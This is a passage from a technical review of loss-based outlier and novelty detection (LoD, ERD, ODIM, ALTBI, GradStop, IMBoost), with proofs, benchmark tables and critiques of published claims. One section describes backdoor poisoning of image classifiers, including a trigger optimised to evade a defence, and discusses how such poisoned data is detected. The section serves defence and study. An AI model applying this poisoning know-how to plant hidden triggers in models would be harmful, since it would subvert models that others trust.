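- The network is very wide, starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent on the squared error.

The stopping time is proportional to ‖C‖²/λ, where C is the matrix of cluster centres and λ measures how well the network can tell the centres apart. As two centres approach each other, λ goes to zero and the stopping time grows without limit. In theory, outliers close to the in-distribution data therefore take longer to fit.

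With m known classes, the theorem allows at most a fraction 1/(4(m−1)) of each cluster to have wrong labels, which is 6.25% for five classes. In the experiment with five known CIFAR-10 classes, each class had 4,000 labelled images and 500 images in the pool. The pool images were mislabelled unless their true class matched the artificial label, so about 11% of the images in a typical class had a wrong label. ERD still worked, which suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary. The condition also rules out applying the theorem to LoD, whose pool can contain as many inliers as the labelled set.

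### How well ERD detects new classes

The main experiments split one dataset's classes into known and new ones, with equal numbers of inliers and outliers in the pool. The table compares AUROC for three methods. The plain ensemble uses only the labelled inliers. The binary classifier learns to distinguish the labelled inliers from the pool and also stops early.

| Known and new classes | Plain ensemble | Binary classifier | ERD |
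|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, digits 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, five and five | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 and 50 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

ERD performed best of the three methods every time, even though it used three models and the plain ensemble used five. Its lead over the binary classifier suggests class labels help, especially when there are many classes. With five models, ERD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.93, and training the models from scratch instead of fine-tuning them raised it to 0.96.

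Detection was still far from reliable. At a threshold that caught 95% of the outliers, three-model ERD wrongly flagged 43% of the CIFAR-10 inliers and 59% of the CIFAR-100 inliers. The plain ensemble wrongly flagged 61% and 65%, respectively.

ERD reached an average AUROC of 0.91 on a benchmark of medical images, up from the previous best of 0.85. That average includes easy outliers, such as images of an entirely different kind. For new diseases in chest X-rays, the AUROC was only 0.77 on one collection and 0.46, no better than guessing, on another.

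The training curves help explain why near outliers are difficult to detect. ERD reached its stopping point within 10 epochs on every dataset. With far outliers, the network fitted the pool's outliers long before accuracy on held-out inliers began to fall. When the outliers were held-out CIFAR-10 classes, this accuracy began to fall around epoch 8, before the network had fitted all the outliers. Early learning and memorisation overlapped, so no stopping time could completely separate inliers from outliers.

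### What LoD's proposition proves

Geng and colleagues base their theory on the linear model of Liu, Razavian and colleagues. Let θ be the classifier's weight vector, so that θ·v measures how far it has learned the direction that separates the classes. Their Proposition 1 gives a lower bound on the loss gap:

mean inlier loss − mean outlier loss ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−θ·v + ½‖θ‖²σ²) − O(R/√n)

Both means are over the wild data. R is the largest possible loss and n is the number of wild samples, so the last term shrinks as n grows.

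Even without the last term and with σ close to 0, the bound is positive only if θ·v exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. But the proposition relies on a lemma about early learning, and in the original proof that phase ends as soon as θ·v reaches 0.1. The bound is then 1 − 2e^(−0.1) ≈ −0.81, and it is lower earlier in training, so it does not guarantee a gap at any time the lemma covers.

Calculating the loss gap exactly gives a better result. Let m be θ·x, with its sign set so that m is positive when the model favours the sample's true class. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) if the label is correct and log(1 + e^m) if it is wrong. Because 1 + e^m = e^m (1 + e^(−m)), the wrong-label loss minus the correct-label loss is exactly m. The average gap is therefore the average of m, which is θ·v.

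| θ·v | Bound in Proposition 1 | Exact expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.81 | 0.1 |
| 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 3 |

The expected gap is positive as soon as the classifier points even slightly in the right direction. So a gap does appear early in this model, as claimed, but the bound is too loose to prove it.

Both the bound and the exact value describe group averages, but K-means has to sort single images. A difference of 0.1 between the averages is of little use if the losses within each group vary by 0.5. The theorem of Liu, Razavian and colleagues implies that, if the two clouds are tight enough, the classifier predicts the true class of more than 99.99% of the mislabelled points at the end of early learning. Each of those points has a loss above ln 2, while a correctly labelled point that the classifier gets right has a loss below ln 2, so a single threshold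 would separate the groups almost perfectly. Photographs do not form such tight clouds, so experiments are needed to show how well their losses separate.

Both calculations also treat a sample's random deviation from its class centre as independent of θ. But θ is trained on those same samples, and memorisation consists of adapting θ to their individual deviations, so neither formula can predict how long the gap lasts.

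### Can most of the extra class have wrong labels?

Proposition 1 assumes that fewer than half of the labels are wrong. At π = 0.1, nine in ten images labelled K+1 are inliers, so most of that class is mislabelled. But a batch also contains 96 labelled images for every 32 wild ones, so the 28.8 mislabelled images are only 22.5% of the batch. They carry 45% of the weight in the loss that Geng and colleagues print, because it averages the labelled and wild images separately.

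Both shares are below one half, but LoD still differs from the linear model, where the two classes are the same size and contain the same number of errors. In LoD, all the errors are in class K+1, and the outliers that truly belong there make up only 2.5% of the batch.

A test by Geng and colleagues suggests that the limit of one half is not critical. They used six CIFAR-10 classes as the inliers and filled each batch with one labelled image for every six wild ones, instead of the usual three labelled images for every wild one. At π = 0.1, mislabelled images then made up 77% of the batch, but FPR95 was only 3.07%, compared with 2.56% at the usual ratio. The test is less informative if the code averages the two parts of the batch separately, because the weight of the wrong labels would then have stayed at 45%.

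LoD needs only the right ranking, which wrong labels don't change in the ideal case, so it doesn't need the majority of correct labels that a network needs to recover each image's true class. The ratio does change the size of the gap. If the code takes a single average over the batch, the ideal loss of a clear inlier at π = 0.1 falls from 1.47 at a ratio of 3:1 to 0.17 at 1:6, and random variation can more easily hide such a small gap.

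### Why did 500 epochs not hurt LoD?

ERD stops within 10 epochs to avoid memorisation, whereas LoD normally trains for 100. Geng and colleagues also tried longer training and measured the FPR95 of the final detector:

| Epochs | CIFAR-100 inliers, Textures outliers | Six known and four new CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.79% | 2.56% |
| 200 | 4.17% | 2.37% |
| 300 | 4.02% | 2.36% |
| 400 | 3.82% | 2.33% |
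| 500 | 3.60% | 2.31% |

Detection kept improving, though accuracy on the CIFAR-100 classes fell from 73.30% to 72.28%. Geng and colleagues conclude that early learning lasts unusually long in LoD because most labels in the batches are correct throughout training.

A low share of wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation. Yue and Jha's network eventually memorised all its labels when only 17% of them were wrong. Liu, Razavian and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, and reached 86.98% accuracy with ordinary training and 91.16% with their method of preventing memorisation.

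Other parts of the LoD set-up should also slow memorisation. The network uses dropout, which slowed memorisation most effectively in experiments by Arpit and colleagues. If the labelled set and the pool are about the same size, the 3:1 batches also mean that the network trains on each labelled image three times as often as each wild one. The network is fairly small, with 2.2 million parameters, but this seems to matter less. A network with 21.3 million parameters did slightly better after 100 epochs, with an FPR95 of 2.29% on the held-out CIFAR-10 classes.

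The gap may also have closed without making the filter fail, because LoD averages each image's loss over all epochs. Suppose inliers have a loss of 0.75 and outliers a loss of 0 for 50 epochs, after which the network memorises every image and all losses are 0. The averages are 0.375 and 0 after 100 epochs, and 0.075 and 0 after 500. K-means finds the same two groups in both cases, because dividing every average by five does not change the clusters.

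The epoch test can't show whether the gap lasts or remains only in the average loss. It measures the final detector's performance, not the losses. In the published algorithm, the detector trains for the same number of epochs as the filter, so more training may have improved the detector directly rather than through better filtering. Separate loss curves for wild inliers and outliers over all 500 epochs would show whether the gap lasts.

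### Confidence can also peak before training ends

Long training can harm confidence scores too, even when all the labels are correct. In 2023, *Unleashing Mask* tracked the energy score of classifiers trained only on labelled inliers. FPR95 was best around epoch 60 and then got worse, although the loss on test images was still falling. The same pattern appeared with several outlier sets, network architectures and learning-rate schedules.

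The proposed cause is that the network memorises atypical images. The images the classifier learned only after epoch 60 looked unusual for their class. As the network fitted them, it became more confident in general, including on outliers, and the scores of in-distribution images and outliers overlapped more. Timing alone cannot prove this explanation, because the network also changes in other ways late in training.

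A further experiment supports this. *Unleashing Mask* switches off randomly chosen weights in a trained classifier, which raises the loss mainly on atypical images, and takes the resulting average loss as a target. It then fine-tunes the full network until the loss rises to that target, so that the network forgets some of what it memorised. This lowered the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

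These results make it harder to compare loss with confidence. LoD's average includes the early epochs, whereas papers normally measure softmax confidence at the end of training, when it may detect outliers less well than it did earlier. Choosing the best epoch directly would require known outliers, so *Unleashing Mask* derives its target from inliers alone.

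## When do outliers have the higher loss instead of the lower?

LoD picks its candidate outliers from the samples with the lowest losses, whereas methods that train on a mixed pool without any class labels flag those with the highest. These methods suit tasks such as searching a bank's payment records for fraud, where nobody has sorted the data into known classes. Their training target is usually the input itself. An autoencoder, for example, compresses each sample and tries to reproduce it, and its loss is the reconstruction error. Every sample therefore has a correct target, while LoD gives every inlier in the pool a wrong one. The autoencoder's loss is lower for inliers because they outnumber the outliers and resemble one another.

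### Why the inliers' losses fall first

*Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping*, a 2023 paper, splits the average loss over the pool into two parts:

L = (1−π) L_in + π L_out

When the outlier share π is 0.1, lowering the inliers' average loss by 0.1 reduces the total loss by 0.09, while the same improvement on the outliers reduces it by only 0.01.

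The direction of the gradients matters too. A small training step changes the loss of sample i by about

Δℓ_i ≈ −η g_i · ḡ

where g_i is the gradient of that sample's loss, ḡ is the average gradient over the pool and η is the step size. A sample's loss therefore falls quickly if the step that suits the whole pool also suits that sample. Suppose 90 inliers each have the gradient (1, 0), while five outliers have (0, 3) and another five have (0, −3). The outliers' gradients cancel, so ḡ is (0.9, 0). The product g_i · ḡ is 0.9 for an inlier and 0 for an outlier, so the outliers' losses stay where they are, although their gradients are three times as long.

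Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found this pattern in *GradStop* (2024) when they trained an autoencoder on a dataset with 0.96% outliers. On average, a single outlier had a larger gradient than a single inlier, but the inliers' gradients added up to more. The effect doesn't require an autoencoder. The gradients also favoured the inliers in an earlier method, described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), in which a network learns to recognise how far an image has been rotated.

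### ODIM stops training early

Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2023) named this the inlier-memorisation effect in *ODIM*. They trained a variational autoencoder, a generative model whose loss approximates the negative log-likelihood of the input, on Cardio, a dataset containing some outliers. The losses of inliers and outliers moved apart during the first 40 updates, but after 500 updates they overlapped almost completely. Each update uses only one batch, so the best time to stop is often before training has gone through the whole dataset once.

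Without labels, nobody can look up when that moment is. ODIM estimates it from the shape of the losses:

1. Every ten updates, fit a mixture of two bell curves to the losses.
2. Measure how far apart the two curves are.
3. Stop after ten checks without a new maximum, and go back to the network with the largest distance.
4. Repeat this with ten networks and average each sample's losses.

ODIM had the highest average AUROC of the methods compared on both the 46 tabular datasets (0.757) and the six image datasets (0.813) from the ADBench collection.

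Whether outliers have the higher loss depends on how the data is scaled. For a simple linear model with random starting weights, Kim and colleagues prove that the expected squared gradient grows with the fourth power of the input's size, so doubling an input makes its gradient about four times as long. Standardisation, which shifts every variable to an average of 0, puts most inliers near the origin and leaves the outliers with more influence. Scaling every variable to the range from 0 to 1 avoids much of this problem. On 30 tabular datasets, this scaling gave an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.760 for standardisation.

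### ALTBI removes outliers during training

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2024) report in *ALTBI* that ODIM's stopping rule often picks the wrong update, sometimes one where the effect is absent. They also varied the outlier share of one dataset from 1% to 9% and found that the effect was clearer with fewer outliers, so their method tries to keep outliers out of the training signal.

ALTBI starts with batches of 128 samples. After ten ordinary updates, it makes each batch 3% larger than the one before, so the 80th batch has about 1,300. It leaves out the 8% of samples with the highest losses in each batch. It has no stopping rule and scores each sample by its average loss over updates 61 to 80. In the comparison by Cho and colleagues, ALTBI had the best average AUROC across all 57 ADBench datasets.

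Garg and colleagues' method also leaves out the samples with the highest losses, but here those samples are probably inliers, because the whole pool is labelled negative.

Cho and colleagues prove that the share of outliers in the trimmed batches shrinks towards zero as long as the effect persists. Their proof sets the cutoff at the inliers' average loss, which nobody knows in practice. Removing a fixed 8% of samples can't achieve the same result if outliers are common. In a pool with 20% outliers, even a perfect ranking would leave 12 outliers among every 92 samples that ALTBI keeps.

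### GradStop watches the gradients

Like ODIM, GradStop chooses when to stop, but it looks at whether the gradients still favour the inliers. It measures the cohesion of a set of gradients:

C = ‖Σ g_i‖ / Σ ‖g_i‖

Cohesion is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel. GradStop has no labels, so it uses the samples with the smallest gradients as stand-ins for inliers and those with the largest as stand-ins for outliers. Training continues while the first set is clearly more cohesive than the second, and ends once the difference is small and has not grown for a set number of epochs. GradStop also compares the two sets' total gradients at the start and keeps the untrained network if they point in very different directions.

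Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested this on 47 tabular datasets and compared it with *EntropyStop* (2024), which bases the decision on the entropy of the losses. DeepSVDD, one of the models in the table, maps the data into a sphere, shrinks the sphere and scores each sample by its distance from the centre. The middle columns give average AUROC.

| Model | Full training | EntropyStop | GradStop | Datasets improved by GradStop |
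|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSVDD | 0.502 | 0.51 | 0.648 | 38 of 47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.758 | 0.769 | 0.775 | 24 of 47 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.747 | 17 of 47 |

The large gain for DeepSVDD is weak evidence for the inlier-memorisation effect. The fully trained DeepSVDD did no better than chance, and on some datasets its performance fell from the first epoch, so GradStop can help just by keeping the untrained network. The autoencoder's gain is better evidence, but it is small. Isolation Forest, an older method that uses random trees instead of a neural network, had a lower average AUROC of 0.762 but a slightly better average rank across the datasets (4.87 against 5.02).

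The variational autoencoder hardly benefited because it rarely got worse with further training. That seems to conflict with the overlapping losses on Cardio. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the constraints on the model's internal representation make it fit outliers more slowly, but the same kind of model fitted them quickly in ODIM's example. The length of the useful period evidently depends on the dataset and network details.

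### A theory of the window

None of these methods explains how long the gap should last, and the proofs for ALTBI assume that it exists. Kim and Kim (2026), in *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?*, derive it for a simple autoencoder. They write each sample as

x_i = μ_g(i) + ξ_i + o_i

Here μ_g(i) is the centre of the cluster that the sample belongs to, ξ_i is ordinary variation within the cluster, and o_i is an extra shift that is zero for inliers. The variation has a length of at most ε_c, and outliers make up at most a share ρ of each cluster. If δ is the smallest distance between two cluster centres, an outlier is well separated when

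‖o_i‖ > δ + 2ε_c

Inliers from the two closest clusters can be up to δ + 2ε_c apart, so a well-separated outlier has moved further than that from its usual place.

By the theorem, there are two training steps, T1 and T2, between which every well-separated outlier has a higher loss than every inlier. If all the outliers are well separated, a loss threshold can separate them from the inliers without error during this window. The guarantee ends at T2, but the gap may last longer.

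The proof starts by treating all the inputs in a cluster as identical. The network must then produce the same output for all of them, and the best output is the average of their targets. Suppose a cluster has 100 samples whose targets are identical, except that five are shifted by 1 in the same direction. The average moves by 0.05, so the squared error is 0.0025 for an inlier and 0.9025 for an outlier. With 25 outliers, the errors are 0.0625 and 0.5625, and with 50 they are equal. Real inputs within a cluster differ, and the network eventually uses those differences to fit the outliers as well. The rest of the proof bounds how far real training can drift from the simplified version before T2.

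According to the theorem, the window is longer when:

- the clusters are tight and far apart;
- they are of similar size;
- outliers are rare;
- the starting weights already reproduce the cluster centres fairly well.

Greater distance between clusters lengthens the window, but it also raises δ + 2ε_c, so outliers must lie further away to count as well separated. Tighter clusters lengthen the window and lower δ + 2ε_c.

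The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer in which only the first half, the encoder, learns. Kim and Kim stress that it doesn't restrict the number of hidden units. But one of its conditions is that small changes to the weights can move the outputs at the cluster centres in any direction, which is impossible if the hidden layer is narrower than the input. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to autoencoders whose single hidden layer compresses the data, as it normally does.

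### What the simulations found

To test the theorem's predictions, Kim and Kim generated 2,000 points in two dimensions, in three clusters with centres 16 units apart. Unlike in the theorem, both halves of the autoencoder learned. They defined the window as the longest unbroken run of epochs with an AUROC of at least 0.9, and changed one factor at a time:

| Factor | Change | Window, in epochs |
|---|---|---|
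| Outlier share | 0.03 to 0.25 | 391 to 94 |
| Largest to smallest cluster | 1:1 to 27:1 | 596 to 462 |
| Spread within clusters | 1.0 to 4.0 | 372 to 193 |
| Error of the starting weights | 0.40 to 0.60 | 472 to 362 |

Every change shortened the window, as the theorem predicts. Raising the outlier share had the largest effect, and it also lowered the best AUROC from 0.968 to 0.929. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because something other than the listed factors also affects the window's length. The balanced clusters in the second row had a spread of 1.5 and a window of 596 epochs, but the tighter clusters in the third row had a window of only 372.

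The outliers in these simulations could be as close as 10 units to a cluster centre, but the theorem requires a shift of more than 16. Many of them probably did not meet that condition, which may be why AUROC stayed below 1. This suggests that a useful but imperfect loss gap appears under weaker conditions than the theorem requires.

### Small gains on real data

Two recommendations follow from the theory. The first is to replace raw inputs with features from a large pre-trained network, which should make the clusters tighter. The second is to start from a running average of the weights over the first 50 updates, which should preserve what the updates have in common, mostly the inliers' structure, and smooth out the irregular influence of outliers.

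Across the 57 ADBench datasets, the changes raised ALTBI's average AUROC from 0.757 to 0.766 and ODIM's from 0.751 to 0.757. These gains are small, partly because both methods already used pre-trained features for images and text. In a separate comparison that started from raw inputs, the changes helped on CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST (images of clothing) and the average of 47 tabular datasets, with an especially large gain on CIFAR-10. They did not help on SVHN (images of house numbers), where Kim and Kim say the pre-trained features did not form compact enough clusters.

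An average AUROC of 0.766 is far from the perfect separation in the theorem. Real pools contain outliers close to the inliers, and some contain outliers close to one another.

### The rule for the sign of the gap

In both LoD and autoencoders, the group whose targets agree with most of the training signal gets the low loss. In LoD, training on the labelled inliers works against the extra label on the pool's inliers, but not on clear outliers. In an autoencoder, the targets don't conflict, and the strongest signal comes from what most of the pool has in common.

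The strongest signal need not come from the largest group. In the earlier example, the ten outliers made no progress because their gradients cancelled. If all ten had the gradient (0, 3), the average would be (0.9, 0.3) and the product g_i · ḡ would be 0.9 for both groups. With (0, 4) it would be 0.9 for the inliers and 1.6 for the outliers, whose losses would then fall faster even though they are only a tenth of the pool. In general, if the gradients are identical within each group and the two groups' gradients are at right angles, the outliers' losses fall faster when

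π a_out² > (1−π) a_in²

where a_out and a_in are the lengths of the gradients. Outliers often start with higher losses, so they may need to fall faster for some time before the gap changes sign.

*Clustering and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with L2 Normalized Deep Auto-Encoder Representations* (2018) points out that reconstruction error works for detecting anomalies when the normal data come from one class and the anomalies from many, but fails in the reverse case. Kang, Park and Kim (2026), in *Memorize Early, Then Query*, warn that a network may fit outliers first if they are more densely clustered than the inliers. Their extreme case is a measurement error that puts all the outliers at a single point.

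This matters for detecting new classes, because images of a new class resemble one another. If a clinic's pool contains 26 known skin conditions and many photographs of one new disease, there is no reason to expect an autoencoder to learn the new disease last. The same similarity would help LoD, since learning the extra label on one image of the disease would help the model learn it on the others.

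### Poisoned data has the low loss

Backdoor attacks test the rule. The attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images and makes sure they all have the same label. The trained network works normally on ordinary images but assigns that label to any image with the trigger. The poisoned images are a minority, and in many attacks their labels are wrong. If the order of learning depended on how common images are or whether their labels are correct, the network would fit the poisoned images last.

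Outliers have the lower loss when the network fits them before the ordinary data. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine backdoor attacks and trained a standard network on each version. The loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in all nine cases, and in six it was close to zero after two epochs. Every poisoned image pairs the trigger with the same label, and no clean image pairs it with a different one, so the network can learn this link quickly. It needs many more features to recognise ordinary airplanes or cats. Stronger attacks and higher poisoning rates made the loss on poisoned images fall even faster.

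A detector that flags high losses would therefore miss these images, but flagging low losses isn't reliable either. The results are averages, and some poisoned images keep a high loss. After about epoch 20, many clean images have a low loss too. Some attacks also succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so missing a few can leave the backdoor in place.

Li, Koren and colleagues therefore widen the gap during early training by changing the loss ℓ to

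sign(ℓ − 0.5) · ℓ

When an image's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual, but when it is below 0.5, training pushes it back up. The losses of clean images tend to stay near 0.5, while those of poisoned images fall so quickly that they end up lower despite the push. The method then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest losses and trains the network to unlearn them. This was enough to remove the backdoor even when half of the data was poisoned, because all the poisoned images depended on the same link between the trigger and the target label.

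Later work has found limits to this behaviour. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) compared training a whole network with training only the last layers of a pre-trained one. When only the last layers were trained, many clean images had some of the lowest losses, and clean and poisoned images were hard to tell apart, possibly because pre-trained features already make clean images easy. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) objects that the original finding mainly concerns early training and does not distinguish between types of attack. The finding does mainly concern early training, but the original experiment compared nine attacks, two of which slowed the effect.

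An attacker who knows about the defence can also try to make poisoned images harder to learn. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests this against a defence in which a side branch of the network absorbs easily learned patterns. The attacker optimised the trigger so that the branch would not learn it. When the defender trained a new network, the branch learned the trigger anyway, and the attack succeeded only 0.01% of the time. This is only one attack on one defence, but it fits the argument that a trigger has to be easy to learn to work.

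### Why small groups of inliers look like outliers

A rare kind of inlier contributes little to the average gradient, so its loss falls late. In the proof by Kim and Kim, the time allowed for fitting all the clusters is roughly proportional to 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smallest cluster. With the same learning rate, a smallest cluster of 100 samples can need ten times as long as one of 1,000. Until the network fits the smallest cluster, its members have high losses and look like outliers. Meanwhile, the network may start to fit real outliers in the larger clusters, so uneven cluster sizes shorten the window in which inliers have lower losses than outliers.

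Softmax confidence has a similar bias, which LoD can avoid if its labelled set contains the rare class in the right proportion. An autoencoder has no labelled set, so if its pool contains 20 photographs of a rare known condition and 500 of a new disease, the known condition may well get the higher loss.

Some groups of inliers are also harder to reproduce for reasons other than size. *ARES* (2022) describes an autoencoder trained on all ten handwritten digits. An error of 0.06 was high for a 1 or a 9 but low for a 2 or an 8, so a single cutoff would treat the digits unequally. ARES instead takes into account the errors of the most similar training samples. This corrects for hard-to-reproduce groups, but it could also make a tight group of outliers in a contaminated pool look normal, because their closest neighbours would be outliers too.

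The pool alone can't show whether a small, dense group consists of rare inliers or of outliers, so Kang and colleagues ask a person. Their method, IMBoost, begins like ALTBI and then requests labels in five rounds, with a budget of 1% of the dataset. It fits two bell curves to the losses and chooses samples near the boundary, where the estimated probability of being an inlier is closest to 0.4. Further training minimises

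L_trimmed + 2 L_known inliers − L_known outliers

so it lowers the loss of the labelled inliers and raises that of the labelled outliers. Asking about the samples with the most extreme losses worked worse than choosing at random, presumably because the network had already ranked most of them correctly.

On the 57 ADBench datasets, IMBoost reached an average AUROC of 0.847, nearly 5% better than the next best method that also used labels. The proof that IMBoost widens the loss gap assumes that outliers already have the higher average loss when labelling begins, so it doesn't cover pools in which a dense group of outliers has pulled the outliers' average loss below the inliers'. IMBoost mostly queries labels for points near the boundary, so it may not query such a group if the group's losses are very low.

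## How much does a loss gap gain over confidence when unlabelled data is available?

LoD needs an unlabelled pool to produce its loss gap, but the same pool can also improve a confidence score. Outlier Exposure, for example, uses it to train a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar images. Comparing LoD with an ordinary classifier's confidence therefore measures the combined gain from the extra data and the loss gap. When every method has the same pool, the loss gap adds little on easy outliers but much more on new classes from the same dataset, especially when outliers are rare.

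### On easy outliers, most of the gain comes from the pool

Geng and colleagues followed the set-up of the WOODS and SAL experiments. They split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in half, kept the labels of one half and mixed the other half with outliers to form the unlabelled pool. The outliers came from one of five datasets: house numbers, places, textures and two versions of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. They put part of each outlier dataset in the pool and the rest in the test set. The table gives averages over the five datasets at an outlier share (π) of 0.1.

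| Method | Uses the pool | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | no | 50.04% | 0.911 |
| KNN+ | no | 10.30% | 0.980 |
| Outlier Exposure | yes | 7.38% | 0.984 |
| WOODS | yes | 3.77% | 0.991 |
| SAL | yes | 0.71% | 0.998 |
| LoD | yes | 0.48% | 0.999 |

FPR95 falls by 49.56 percentage points from MSP to LoD. Outlier Exposure, which still scores images by softmax confidence, accounts for 42.66 of those points, or 86%. SAL's gradient filter lowers FPR95 by another 6.67 points, and LoD lowers it by a further 0.23. The unlabelled pool's contribution may be larger, because the methods without a pool had labels for all 50,000 images, while the others had labels for only 25,000.

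MSP is also a weak baseline among methods that don't use wild data. KNN+ measures an image's distance to its nearest training examples, using features from a network trained to place similar images close together. It comes close to Outlier Exposure without training on any outliers. This result does not hold on CIFAR-100, where Du and colleagues report an FPR95 of 46.40% for KNN+ and 18.89% for Outlier Exposure.

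On CIFAR-100, SAL averages 1.88% and LoD 1.63%, a lead too small to show that losses make a better filter than gradients. Either of two small changes to SAL closes more than half of the gap. Du and colleagues got 1.72% by adding the pool images that the filter had not flagged to the second stage's inliers, and 1.73% by computing one gradient direction for the whole pool instead of one for each predicted class. The SAL figures in Geng and colleagues' comparison are also identical to those Du and colleagues had published, so the two methods were probably not run side by side.

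These benchmarks leave little room for improvement. LoD has an FPR95 of exactly 0 on house numbers and both versions of LSUN, for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The outliers in the pool come from the same source as those in the test set, so a detector can learn general features of that source's images, such as framing or sharpness, without learning anything about their classes.

### New classes from the same dataset

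Geng and colleagues therefore built harder tests. In the first, six randomly chosen CIFAR-10 classes are known and the other four are new. The labelled set has 15,000 images of the known classes, and the pool mixes another 15,000 with images of the new ones. A Tiny ImageNet version has 20 known and 180 new classes. Both results are averages over five random choices of the known classes. The table gives FPR95 for each outlier share:

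| Method | CIFAR-10, π = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Tiny ImageNet, π = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 30.83% | 13.77% | 6.40% | 82.30% | 76.13% | 67.45% |
| Energy training | 38.36% | 9.16% | 2.95% | 88.48% | 75.93% | 58.84% |
| WOODS | 32.33% | 17.89% | 12.82% | 74.60% | 70.60% | 68.01% |
| SAL | 12.95% | 12.76% | 12.95% | 48.35% | 48.17% | 49.19% |
| LoD | 2.56% | 2.32% | 2.19% | 47.61% | 46.44% | 45.24% |

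On CIFAR-10 at π = 0.1, LoD accepts about a twelfth as many outliers as Outlier Exposure and a fifth as many as SAL. This is the best evidence that the loss gap itself is useful, because all five methods had the same kind of unlabelled pool. The comparison leaves out plain MSP, so it measures the gain over the confidence of a model already trained on the pool.

LoD's advantage over energy training shrinks from 35.80 points at π = 0.1 to 0.76 points at π = 0.9. Energy training treats the whole pool as outliers, which mislabels nine in ten images at π = 0.1 but only one in ten at π = 0.9. Filtering the pool therefore helps less at the higher share. Tests with four known CIFAR-10 classes and 50 new classes from CIFAR-100 show the same pattern, with energy training going from 36.18% to 2.18% and LoD from 1.96% to 1.90%. At π = 0.9, however, energy training is less accurate on the known classes,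 averaging 89.58% over the four hard benchmarks compared with 91.50% for LoD.

SAL's results hardly change with π, and at π = 0.9 all three methods that do no filtering beat it on CIFAR-10, though WOODS only narrowly. We would expect this if SAL's filter kept missing outliers that the classifier confidently assigns to a known class, because more outliers in the pool would then bring more misses of the same kind. But SAL's results are just as flat on textures, which are much easier to detect, so the pattern doesn't prove that model bias is the cause.

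The results at π = 0.9 need some caution. A pool with 15,000 inliers would need 135,000 outliers, but the four new classes have only about 20,000 training images. So either the pool had fewer inliers or the training repeated the outliers. Abbas and colleagues point out that WOODS and SAL fix the share of outliers in every batch, whereas a real pool mixes them at random. If LoD also fixed this share, the network could have trained on each outlier almost ten times as often as on each pool inlier. That alone would lower the outliers' losses and widen the gap.

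The tests also leave out ERD, the closest earlier method based on early learning. ERD's best AUROC was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 with five known and five new classes, compared with 0.994 for LoD with six known and four new classes at π = 0.1. The splits and networks differ, so the size of LoD's lead is uncertain.

### Why is Tiny ImageNet so much harder?

At the threshold that accepts 95% of inliers, LoD still accepts nearly half of the outliers on Tiny ImageNet. At π = 0.1, this rate (FPR95) is less than a point lower than SAL's, although LoD's AUROC is clearly higher (0.916 against 0.867). LoD therefore ranks typical images better, but someone who needs to keep false alarms on familiar images at 5% would gain almost nothing by switching from SAL.

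Rare outliers do not seem to be the main reason. Tiny ImageNet has 500 training images per class, so a pool with about 5,000 inliers and π = 0.1 contains some 560 outliers, or about three for each new class. At π = 0.9 the pool can contain many more of each, yet LoD's FPR95 falls only from 47.61% to 45.24%.

The small labelled set is a more likely cause. Each known class has about 250 labelled images, a tenth as many as in the CIFAR-10 test. For a pool inlier to keep a high loss, the network needs similar images with correct labels, and there may be too few of them. The second stage could also be limiting performance. In both LoD and SAL, the final detector starts from a classifier that has learned only the known classes, and training on 20 such small classes may not produce features that separate them from the other 180. Geng and colleagues report only the final detector's performance, so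 we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

### When does LoD lose to SAL?

LoD does better on the standard benchmarks with a few exceptions, although Geng and colleagues describe it as better across all datasets and outlier shares. With CIFAR-100 as the inliers, Places as the outliers and π = 0.5, SAL has an FPR95 of 1.27% and LoD 1.53%. At π = 0.9, SAL is also slightly ahead in average AUROC, 0.9988 to 0.9986.

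The ratio of labelled to wild images in each batch matters more than these exceptions. All of LoD's main results use 3:1. The table gives FPR95 for other ratios at π = 0.1, with SAL's result in the last row:

| Labelled : wild | CIFAR-100, places | CIFAR-100, textures | CIFAR-10, six and four classes | Four CIFAR-10 and ten CIFAR-100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:6 | 10.50% | 8.88% | 3.07% | 8.30% |
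| 1:3 | 8.21% | 8.09% | 2.78% | 7.04% |
| 1:1 | 4.08% | 6.17% | 2.57% | 2.52% |
| 3:1 | 3.34% | 4.79% | 2.56% | 1.50% |
| 6:1 | 3.91% | 3.63% | 2.33% | 1.13% |
| SAL | 3.53% | 5.73% | 12.95% | 4.76% |

In the places test, performance gets worse when the ratio rises from 3:1 to 6:1, although Geng and colleagues write that it consistently improves as the ratio rises. Accuracy on the known classes also falls in this test, from 73.14% at 1:3 to 71.38% at 6:1.

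LoD does worse than SAL on both places and textures when there are equal numbers of labelled and wild images. Its small lead on the standard benchmarks therefore depends on the ratio of labelled to wild images, which someone without known outliers could not tune. But when CIFAR-10 is split into six and four classes, LoD beats SAL by a wide margin at every ratio.

### How does Medix compare?

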